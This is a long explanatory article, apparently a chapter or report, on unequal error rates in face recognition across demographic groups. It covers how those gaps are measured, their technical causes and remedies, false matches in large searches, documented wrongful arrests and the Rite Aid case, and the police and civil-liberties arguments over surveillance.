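Gini = average gap between two groups / (2 × average rate)
```

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same error rate, and close to 1 when one group has nearly all the errors. An international standard requires testers to report both it and the ratio to the geometric mean.

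Here are two invented algorithms, with false matches per 100,000 comparisons for four groups:

| Algorithm | A | B | C | D | Worst / best | Worst / geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.59 |

For the first algorithm, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and the highest rate, 16, divided by 2 is 8. Three of the six pairs of groups differ by 15 and the other three have equal rates, so the average gap is 7.5. Dividing 7.5 by twice the average rate of 4.75 gives 0.79.

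The second algorithm scores better on two of the three measures, even though it is worse for group C and no better for any other group. Those two measures compare each group with an average, which rises when another group does badly. They also don't reflect the overall level of error, so an algorithm that made ten times as many false matches in every group would get the same scores. A buyer also needs the worst group's actual error rate, which NIST lists beside the summary measures.

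The ratio of worst to best depends on only two of the 50 groups, and the best rate may be based on very few false matches. If the best group had two false matches in a million comparisons instead of one, the ratio would halve, although almost nobody's experience of the system would change. The web page therefore also gives ratios that average over many groups, such as women to men and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35.

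### The industry's case

The Security Industry Association saw the 2019 results as good news. It stressed that the differences were undetectable in the most accurate algorithms, and that NIST had identified six suppliers of such search software, including suppliers to the FBI and US border control. It also argued that error rates can differ by a large ratio and still be very low. In one example, the false match rate was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for black men and 0.1% for black women. The rate for black women was ten times that for white men but still only one in 1,000. Of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots, only four had a false match rate above 1% for any group.

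Companies make the same case with their own results. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* reports that in NIST's June 2023 results its software missed fewer than 0.65% of genuine matches in every group, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. It also says the software's highest false match rate for any group was the lowest in the world by a wide margin. The second claim is more relevant because false matches vary more between groups than missed matches do, but the company does not give the rate.

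The industry is right that good algorithms can have small gaps between groups, and that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. The argument based on small error rates holds for a phone or a passport gate, which makes one comparison at a time, but it is much weaker for searches. At the rates in the association's example, and if comparisons are independent, searching for a white man among 1,000 other white men would produce a false match about 10% of the time, compared with 63% for a black woman among 1,000 other black women.

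The association also pointed out that unequal false match rates do not affect a police search run without a threshold. The outcome then depends on the person who reviews the candidates. Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people do this poorly, and that their accuracy varies with their own sex and race and with those of the faces they review.

### The critics' case and the British police search

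Critics reply that police forces and shops do not always use the best algorithms or the settings at which NIST tested them. One group of critics also argued in Tech Policy Press that NIST's test images are too clean to represent real use. NIST accepts that poor photographs cause more missed matches, and that this can affect some groups of people more than others. But it says the large gaps in false matches appear even with excellent portraits. Bad photographs may widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm, and researchers have not yet measured this fully.

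The strongest support for the critics comes from Britain, where police search for suspects among more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, these were the shares of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the gallery:

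| Person searched for | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The false positive rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that point to somebody else, was 100 times as high for Asian people as for white people, and nearly 140 times as high for black people. The rate for black people was 5.5% overall, but it was about 25 times as high for black women as for black men, and reached nearly one search in ten for black women.

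A higher threshold greatly reduced the gap. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered forces to raise the threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct and some false, but these percentages do not show how many of each.

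The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm and that independent tests had found no statistically significant bias in it. That result applies to the threshold the testers used, and the police could change the threshold again.

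## Why errors differ between groups and what reduces the gap

Misses and false matches have different main causes, so a measure that narrows one gap between groups may not narrow the other. A system misses a match when two photographs of one person look too different, often because one is of poor quality. NIST gives the examples of lighting that under-exposes dark skin or over-exposes fair skin, and of a camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent portraits, because a network can give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another.

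Grother and colleagues also attributed a reversal in the 2019 results to image quality. African Americans had low miss rates on mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had high miss rates on border photographs. Police take mugshots with equipment standardised to give good pictures of people of every race.

### Too few faces of one group in the training data

Training pushes apart the embeddings of different people in the training set. If few of them come from one group, the network learns little about how to tell its members apart, and the embeddings of strangers from the group end up close together. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on East Asian faces, which supports this explanation. These low rates also count against the idea that faces in some groups are simply more alike, since that similarity would not depend on who built the software.

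Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, tested the explanation by training the same network 16 times on different mixes of faces. Fifteen mixes came from a set with 7,000 people in each of four groups, which its makers call African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The sixteenth was a much larger set, 76% Caucasian. These are the shares of test pairs that six of the networks got wrong:

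| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian only | 25.5% | 22.3% | 7.6% | 15.7% |
| African only | 10.2% | 21.3% | 13.2% | 13.9% |
| All groups except African | 17.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| All groups except Caucasian | 6.4% | 6.1% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| All four equally | 5.2% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger set, 76% Caucasian | 3.3% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

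When African faces were left out of training, the error on them was more than three times as high as when all four groups were included. But training on equal numbers from each group did not make the errors equal, and the large unbalanced set gave lower errors for every group than the balanced one.

Whether the large set was also fairer depends on the measure. Kolla and Savadamuthu used the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups, which was almost the same for the balanced set (1.13 points) and the large one (1.16). But the ratio of the Asian error to the Caucasian error roughly doubled, from 1.9 with balanced training to 3.7 with the large set. The network trained without Caucasian faces had the smallest standard deviation, 1.10 points, although it was less accurate than the balanced one for all four groups.

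Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested 89 training sets with different racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. Accuracy was more equal across groups with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three groups than with 25% from each. Training on African faces alone also gave more equal accuracy than the balanced set. Accuracy in the first comparison was only about 75%, where guessing would get about 50%, so the best mix for a commercial system could be quite different. The team also found that Asian and Indian faces in the balanced set filled more of the picture than the others did, although each group had the same number of people.

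Both studies measured accuracy, which mixes the two errors together, and Kolla and Savadamuthu also set a separate threshold for each group. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, applied one threshold to everybody and computed the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the false match rates were. They compared a balanced training set with a larger unbalanced one:

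| Test set | Gini, balanced training | Gini, larger unbalanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) | 0.440 | 0.820 |

Balancing apparently made no difference on RFW and nearly halved the inequality on BFW. But the RFW figures are much less precise than they look. The team's published false match scores for that set all move in steps of about 0.06, the pattern that some 11 false matches spread over four groups would produce. Moving a single false match to another group would then change the score by at least 0.06. BFW is probably the better guide, and balancing did help with false matches there.

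### Hairstyle and the gap between women and men

Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame have tested several explanations for the gap between the sexes, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) brings their results together. In one experiment they trained five networks on the same number of people and pictures, changing only the share of women. These are the miss rates for white men and women in mugshots, at a false match rate of one in 100,000:

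| Women in the training set | Men missed | Women missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 75% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| All | 9.1% | 2.3% |

Training on more women reduced errors on women, but a network trained only on women still missed 2.3% of women, while one trained only on men missed 0.5% of men. A shortage of women in the training data therefore cannot explain that difference.

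Part of the remaining gap comes from how much of the face is visible. Women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face. The face filled 25% to 45% of the picture in most of the women's mugshots and 45% to 70% in most of the men's. The researchers masked the area where women's pictures rarely showed any face, then paired each woman's picture with a man's in which nearly the same area was visible. Black and white women then had the same miss rate as men or a slightly lower one, and the gap among Asian people narrowed. Masking and selection removed information from the men's pictures, so the groups may have become equal partly because men became harder to recognise. None of these experiments isolated the effect of make-up, which could also make two photographs of one woman look less alike.

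The gap in false matches remained after the masking. The researchers then found that the embeddings of different women were closer together than those of different men, and concluded that women's faces are inherently more similar. This is a weak argument because the embeddings came from a network whose training set was only 27% women, and a network that had learned too little about how women differ would give the same result. However, networks trained on equal numbers of men and women still showed the gap, so the composition of the training set is probably not the whole explanation.

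Face measurements did not explain the gap between women and men either. Men's faces vary more in length, which might make them easier to tell apart. The researchers measured 583 women and 480 men with a 3D scanner and compared groups with similar variation in length, then groups with similar proportions. The scores hardly changed.

### Skin tone and lighting

A test by the Florida and Notre Dame group makes skin tone alone an unlikely cause of false matches, although newspapers have often reported that errors rise with darker skin. The group took pairs of mugshots showing different African American men, some with scores high enough to risk a false match and others with middling scores, and asked people to grade the skin tone in each picture from I to VI. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more dark faces, but the two sets of grades were nearly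 the same. The test covered one group and one sex, so it does not rule out an effect between groups.

Skin tone in a photograph is also hard to separate from the lighting. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of pictures for testing face detectors, labels people by ethnicity instead of skin tone, partly because Barack Obama appeared to have different skin tones in two pictures.

Lighting affects misses directly. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, compared pairs of mugshots of the same woman, 33,470 pairs for white women and 82,572 for African American women. The white women's scores were lower, so the system would miss them more often at a shared threshold. Keeping only the 10,000 pairs from each group whose two pictures were closest in brightness reduced the distance between the groups' score distributions by 24%, and keeping only the closest 1,000 reduced it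 by 47%. Selecting pairs based on how brightness varied across the face reduced it by 58%.

Many of the white women's pictures were over-exposed. Among their pictures with a single dominant brightness level, 40% had at least a quarter of the skin close to pure white, which hides the detail a network needs. Selecting better pictures raised scores about three times as much for white women as for black women.

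Pangelinan and colleagues also report from earlier work that two strangers are more likely to be falsely matched when both pictures are too dark or both too bright. The camera can therefore add to a gap that begins in the network. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial faces in which differences between groups were negligible on passport photographs and large on CCTV stills and video. On the CCTV images, Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, and South or Southeast Asian faces produced false matches at two to three times the average rate, and European faces produced almost none.

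The test found a negligible difference between groups on passport photographs, whereas NIST found large gaps using over a billion pairs of real portraits. Artificial faces may be easier to tell apart, or the test may have produced too few false matches on good pictures to reveal a difference. The CCTV result is more useful because NIST's demographic tests do not cover CCTV images. At its default setting, one system found no face in 22% of the pictures, mostly CCTV and video images with small faces. A tester who kept that setting would have dropped many of the hardest cases without noticing.

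### The network and its loss function

Among the four methods that Gwilliam and colleagues compared, design choices mattered less than a complete lack of training data from a group. They trained each method on one group at a time, and the results depended much more on the training group than on the method.

Better designs can reduce errors overall while widening the relative gap between groups. In the experiments on sex and training data, replacing a softmax loss with one that adds a margin between people cut misses of white women from 16.9% to 0.6%, and of white men from 8.5% to 0.2%. The women's miss rate therefore went from twice the men's to about three times. Linghu and colleagues found something similar for false matches. When they doubled the depth of the network, overall accuracy improved, but the Gini coefficient rose from 0.79 to 0.87 on a test that compared every picture with every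 other.

According to Linghu and colleagues, balancing the training data can improve the average similarity score between strangers, but false matches come from the few pairs of strangers with unusually high scores. ArcFace pushes each photograph away from the stored directions of other people but never compares two photographs directly. Linghu and colleagues added a second loss that compares photographs directly. For each photograph, it picks the ten most similar photographs of other people from the same group in the current batch and pushes them away, with the most similar pushed hardest. Training takes less than 1% longer, and the finished network does not need group labels.

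On the all-against-all test, this lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.79 to 0.77 for the smaller network and from 0.87 to 0.80 for the deeper one, and slightly improved recognition. The gains on RFW and BFW were mostly larger, but the all-against-all test is probably the most reliable because it makes the most comparisons. The method helps a little and requires almost no extra resources.

### Better cameras and artificial faces

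Better photographs are the obvious remedy for misses. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that a skin region holds the most detail at medium brightness, and recommends adjusting the light for each person to reach that level. A passport gate can do this, and can also adjust the camera's height or let the traveller try again. A shop camera can't, and nobody can retake an old mugshot. In good portraits, better lighting would leave most of the gap in false matches.

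More varied training data should help most where a developer has few or no faces from a group. Collecting millions of photographs raises problems of consent, so researchers have turned to generating faces, which lets them choose how many to include from each group. The results so far are mixed. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) found a wider gap between the groups recognised best and worst with artificial training faces than with real ones, and the review *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that accuracy was higher for Caucasian faces whichever training set researchers used.

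A more recent set, *SynthFaces* (2026), is balanced by design. Over five tests, the ratio of the worst-off racial group's miss rate to the best-off group's averaged 1.10, against 1.53 for an earlier artificial set. The paper calls this a 40% reduction, but it is 28%. The *SynthFaces* network was also less accurate overall, which can lower the ratio without helping any group. A network that misses 50% of one group and 45% of another has a ratio of 1.1, while one that misses 2% and 1% has a ratio of 2 but is far better for both groups.

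### Moving the threshold

An operator who cannot retrain the network can still change the threshold. Suppose strangers in group A have scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and genuine pairs follow one with an average of 0.80 and the same spread. In group B both averages are 0.05 higher. (The figures are invented.)

| Threshold | False matches per million, A | False matches per million, B | Misses per 1,000, A | Misses per 1,000, B |
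|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for everyone | 32 | 233 | 23 | 6 |
| 0.65 for everyone | 3 | 32 | 67 | 23 |
| 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B | 32 | 32 | 23 | 23 |

The stricter threshold cuts false matches by about 200 per million in group B and 28 per million in group A. However, the system misses nearly three times as many people as before in group A and nearly four times as many in group B. The ratio between the groups' false match rates also rises from about 7 to 9, so anyone who judged the change by that ratio alone would reject it, even though false matches fall in both groups.

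Separate thresholds make both error rates equal between the groups here only because group B's scores are higher by the same amount for pairs of strangers and for genuine pairs. They could not equalize both rates for a group with more errors of both kinds, such as Asian people in NIST's mugshots.

A related method adjusts the scores instead of the threshold. In its simplest form, the program takes each score, subtracts the average score that the person gets against a sample of strangers, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, found that this did not make results fairer at strict thresholds. Versions that also used the person's demographic group generally made results fairer on five existing networks, without lowering accuracy.

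Both methods require the system to know each person's group. A passport records sex and age but usually not ethnicity, and a street camera has no such record, so software would have to guess from the face. Those guesses would sometimes be wrong, and many people belong to more than one group. An impostor would get in more easily if the software placed them in the group with the looser threshold.

The law is another obstacle. American courts apply their most demanding test to government decisions that classify people by race, and EU data protection law prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin unless an exception applies. A police force would have to defend a rule that explicitly set a different standard of evidence for black suspects, even though a supporter could reasonably argue that a single threshold already treats groups unequally, since it exposes some of them to many more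 false matches.

A stricter threshold for everyone avoids these objections, but users may not accept the extra misses. British police did not, and dropped their stricter setting the month after adopting it. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, quote Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, who asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias.

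The Home Office reports no significant gap between groups at some settings of its replacement algorithm. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asks whether police must use those settings or may choose others. False matches are also rare at a strict threshold, so a test may be too small to detect a gap. Suppose a test with equal numbers of black and white people produced three false matches. Even if the error rate were the same for both groups, all three would be for black people one time in eight.

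### What secret training data leave undecided

Academic researchers usually train networks on published sets of millions of pictures, which other researchers can examine. Companies may use far more pictures, and they rarely say whose faces these show. The experiments with balanced data therefore show what can happen, but not why a particular police or border system makes more false matches for one group.

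The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* looked at companies that had submitted several versions of their software to NIST's tests. Some had greatly reduced the gap in error rates between groups in two or three years, both in absolute terms and as a ratio. Others had become more accurate without reducing the ratio, which in some cases had grown. Large gaps are evidently avoidable, but outsiders cannot tell whether the successful companies added training faces, changed the loss function or adjusted the scores afterwards.

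Brendan Klare, who led the 2012 study of mugshots and is now chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that error rates differ about 1.5-fold between racial groups in practice, far less than NIST found. That could be true of his company's software on its customers' photographs, but he gave no data that others could check. To settle how much training data contributes to the gap, a company would have to publish the mix of people in its training set, or train the same large network on two different mixes and let NIST test both.

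## False matches in large searches and the people wrongly accused

A false match rate that hardly matters for unlocking a phone can cause many false alarms in a large search, because each stored face is another chance to mistake a stranger for someone on file.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

The chance that a stranger does not match one particular stored face is 1 − FMR. To avoid a false alarm, the stranger must fail to match all N faces in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times, so

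```
FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N
```

With a false match rate of 10% and two people in the gallery, the false positive identification rate is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This is slightly less than 2 × 10%, or 20%, because a search that falsely matches both people counts as only one false positive. When the gallery size times the false match rate is small, such multiple matches are rare and the false positive identification rate is almost exactly that product.

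These are the shares of strangers who would trigger a match at two invented false match rates, one ten times the other:

| People in the gallery | FMR of one in a million | FMR of one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

A tenfold difference in false match rates between groups is well within the range that NIST has measured. With 10,000 people in the gallery, about 1% of strangers from one group would trigger a match, compared with about 9.5% from the other. In the largest gallery the ratio falls to 1.6, but only because most strangers in both groups now trigger a match.

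The last column assumes that everyone in the gallery belongs to the group with the higher rate. This matters because nearly all false matches are between people of similar origin. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 stored faces came from that group, about 1% of its members would trigger a false match, similar to the rate for everyone else.

NIST warns that the formula applies only to search algorithms that make N separate comparisons. The formula also treats those comparisons as independent, which is only approximately true. Some faces, especially blurred ones, resemble many others, so false matches are concentrated in fewer searches. The formula then overestimates how many strangers trigger an alarm, but those who do may trigger it repeatedly.

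### Nine correct alerts and 995 false ones

In an invented example, cameras compare 100,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000 people, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Ten of the passers-by are on the list, and the system recognises 90% of listed people, so it produces about 9 correct alerts. Each of the other 99,990 is compared with 10,000 people and so has about a 1% chance of triggering a false alert, which adds about 995 false alerts. If officers stopped everyone the system flagged, about 99% of the stops would be mistaken, even though the system classifies about 99% of passers-by correctly.

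The same software at the same threshold would do very well in a police station. If officers checked 1,000 people they had just arrested against the list, and 400 were on it, they would get about 360 correct matches and 6 false ones. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of people checked who are on the list.

An operator can reduce false alerts in the street by raising the threshold. If a stricter setting cut the false match rate to one in 100 million and the hit rate to 80%, the cameras would produce 8 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. Shortening the list to 1,000 people would also cut false alerts to about a tenth, but the police would then miss anyone they had taken off it.

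### Searches that always return somebody

Detectives investigating a past crime often review a ranked list of candidates without setting a threshold, which NIST considers appropriate when a person judges the faces. The software fills the list whether or not the culprit is in the gallery.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes the consequences of a false match in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police wrongly accused of trying to lure a child from a restaurant. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) points out that a search can return a list of hundreds of faces, with the right one far down.

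The software lists the people whose faces are most similar to the culprit's, so the innocent people on the list look like the culprit. A larger gallery tends to contain closer lookalikes. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and genuine pairs average 0.80 with the same spread. The most similar stranger would typically score about 0.58 in a gallery of 10,000 people and about 0.73 in a gallery of 10 million. Nearly a quarter of genuine pairs would score lower than 0.73, so a lookalike could easily outrank the culprit even if both were on file. A grainy image makes this more likely because it lowers the culprit's score.

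Florida's shared police system, FACES, held over 38.5 million mugshots and driving licence photographs in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could search it. A fingerprint search of similar size returned a close but wrong match, which led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield.

### When a witness repeats the software's mistake

Police often show the software's candidate to a witness in a photo line-up, among pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. In an ordinary line-up, an innocent suspect has no particular reason to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. After a face search there is a reason, because the software picked the candidate for looking like the culprit, while the police picked the fillers for looking like the candidate. Even an innocent candidate will therefore usually be the closest match to the witness's memory.

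A witness's pick from a line-up is weaker evidence of guilt when the suspect closely resembles the culprit, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time when the culprit is in the line-up, and pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 8. If the police had thought there was a 20% chance that they had the right person, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 60% of the time even when innocent, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.33, and the probability rises from 20% to 25%.

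Police could reduce the problem by choosing fillers who resemble the person in the crime-scene image. According to the complaint, the written policy of the Jacksonville Beach police, who arrested Dillon, does not cover how to build a line-up after a face search. They also showed Dillon's picture to a witness who had not seen the crime. In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU knew of, a witness had picked the person the software had wrongly suggested from a line-up.

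In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after facial recognition software returned her picture and the victim picked her from a line-up. The Federation of American Scientists notes that surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. In a brief supporting Woodruff's lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge dismissed the suit, finding that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

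### How well people check the results

Police forces rely on a person to reject the wrong candidates, but in experiments people often make mistakes when choosing among candidates. In 2015 the psychologist David White and colleagues in Australia gave people candidate lists of the kind that passport software produces and asked them to find the matching face, if there was one. Students made errors on more than half of the lists showing adults. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners did better by about 20 percentage points but were still wrong roughly 30% of the time.

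People find this hard because the software has already removed the easy wrong answers. The Federation of American Scientists says that the software is often more accurate than the people checking it and makes its mistakes on difficult cases, so the checkers may be unable to correct them.

A reviewer may also lean towards the software's answer. In an experiment published in 2020 by John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin, 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were, some after seeing a label with somebody else's decision about the pair. The labels made volunteers more likely to agree with that decision, but no worse at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The effect was the same whether volunteers thought a computer or a human had made the decision, so hiding the software's role from reviewers would not help, though hiding its score and ranking probably would.

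### How many wrongful arrests are known

As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. The ACLU's July complaint lists 15 people, including Dillon. At least two of those cases became public after March, and the rest of the difference probably comes from what each group chose to count. One of the 15, Willie Allen Lynch, maintained that a 2015 match was false but could not get enough information about the software to challenge it.

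Two more people are missing from the ACLU's list. Jason Killinger was arrested in Reno, Nevada, after a casino's system matched him to someone else, and Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Adding them makes 17 named cases. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another Jacksonville case, involving a 38-year-old man referred to as Nick, who may already be on the list. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but a police report survived.

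Some of these cases took years to come to light:

| Person | Police force | Arrest | Public report | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 10 days |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 | About 30 hours |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 17 months |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | 11 hours |
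| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | March 2026 | Nearly 6 months |

Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma waited longest for her case to become public. Police arrested her in June 2021 at the request of a Maryland force, and the case became public in April 2026. The current count of wrongful arrests therefore almost certainly leaves out some that have already happened. It also leaves out anyone who pleaded guilty or never learned that the police had used a face search. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count because American police forces do not publish a common record of their searches and the results.

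### Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The police had a dim, low-resolution still of a man in a cap from the shop's security video. They used it to search the state's photographs, and the search returned an old driving licence picture of Robert Williams. Detectives put the picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen the thief only in the video, and so compared Williams with the same poor images the software had used.

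Williams is the best-known of the people on the list. In January 2020 officers handcuffed him outside his home, in front of his family, before anyone had asked where he was at the time of the theft. "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed," he said later. During questioning he held the picture of the thief next to his own face to show that they were different people. Prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules that bar Detroit police from arresting anyone based only on a face search followed by a line-up. The line-up rule directly addresses the mistake in his case.

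### Angela Lipps

A woman used a fake identity card in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, and cameras filmed her. According to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo used face recognition on the card, and the software returned a social media photograph of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective, who had not run the search himself, then requested a warrant for Lipps's arrest.

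Even a correct match would only have shown whose face was on the card. The woman who carried it was on video and could have been compared with Lipps without software. The lawsuit says that the woman's build, face and tattoos differed from those of Lipps. Lipps had never been to North Dakota, and bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, but her lawyer had to produce them after her arrest.

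She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations from unrelated earlier cases, before officers took her to North Dakota. A court there set bond at $100,000, which she could not pay. Prosecutors dropped the charges and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car. In September 2026 she sued the city and the detective for $10 million. The account of what the police failed to check comes from her side and has not yet been tested in court.

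### Rite Aid

Shops can accuse people without involving the police. Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The system alerted staff, who confronted customers and sometimes told them to leave. In one shop, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reported that the system "generated thousands of false-positive matches", as quoted by NIST. The FTC's complaint describes one stored picture that set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. One thief could not have visited them all in that time. A good system would have flagged the picture after the first few dozen alerts, since a blurred image that resembles many people can cause more false alarms than thousands of clear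 ones.

The Federation of American Scientists attributes Rite Aid's mistakes partly to poor photographs and untrained staff. The company had also installed the system mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, and false matches were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Residents there were scanned more often and were more likely to be falsely matched each time. In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier.

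### What the police say

Police forces reply that a few mistakes must be weighed against many solved crimes. The New York Police Department says it received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, 68 of them in murder cases. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in its first five years of using it. In 2023 the FBI and a missing children's organisation that uses face recognition in its searches together identified or arrested 68 people suspected of trafficking.

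These are real benefits, and a detective with no other lead has good reason to want a list of candidates. But not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the figures do not show how many of the crimes would have gone unsolved without the software, or how many people the police questioned and released after a false match. If one arrest in 500 had been of the wrong person, New York would have had about six such cases in those five years, and the published totals would not reveal them.

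Police also say that a match is only a lead. The order governing face searches in Jacksonville Beach uses almost those words. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* quotes the Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, on officers who bring him only a match: "I would probably kick you out of my office".

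The rule is sound, but Dillon was arrested while it was in force. Under the Jacksonville Beach order, officers must not rely solely on the search, but the order doesn't specify what other evidence they need or what they must tell the judge when they apply for a warrant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, while the suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant. According to the complaint, a check of licence plate cameras had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area, and the officer left this out of the warrant application. Requiring officers to list the evidence against the match would have helped him more than reminding them again that a match is a lead.

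According to the lawsuit quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the Reno officer who arrested Killinger testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needs corroboration and he had none. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, joined the case in September.

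A federal judge in Kentucky took the same view in November 2026, in Osorio's suit against the detective who arrested him. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue. It does not settle the harder question from Woodruff's case of whether it counts as corroboration when a witness picks the software's lookalike from a line-up.

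## Biometric surveillance: uses, objections and law

Police work was one of the stated purposes of the early systems. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that their face network could be used to look for a person in a large file, such as a police database, or to recognise particular people in real time for security monitoring, location tracking or entry to a building. Turk and Pentland had put criminal identification first in their list of uses. Wilson and colleagues wrote that NIST had developed its fingerprint classifier for the FBI. Rowley tested his detector on portraits from FERET. The US Defense Department's counter-drug programme paid for FERET because it wanted software that could help police, security and intelligence staff.

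### The 2001 Super Bowl

In January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, allowed contractors to point cameras at the turnstiles of the stadium hosting the Super Bowl, the American football final. The software compared the faces of about 100,000 spectators and workers with a file of known criminals. It flagged 19 people, mostly for minor offences, and the police arrested none of them. Nobody published a check of the 19 matches, so the trial did not show whether they were correct.

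Most spectators learned of the search from newspapers, which called the game the "Snooper Bowl". Civil liberties groups objected that the police had put a whole crowd through a line-up without suspecting anyone. Supporters replied that an officer may look at any face in a public place and compare it with a wanted poster, and that a camera only does this faster. Both sides still make these arguments.

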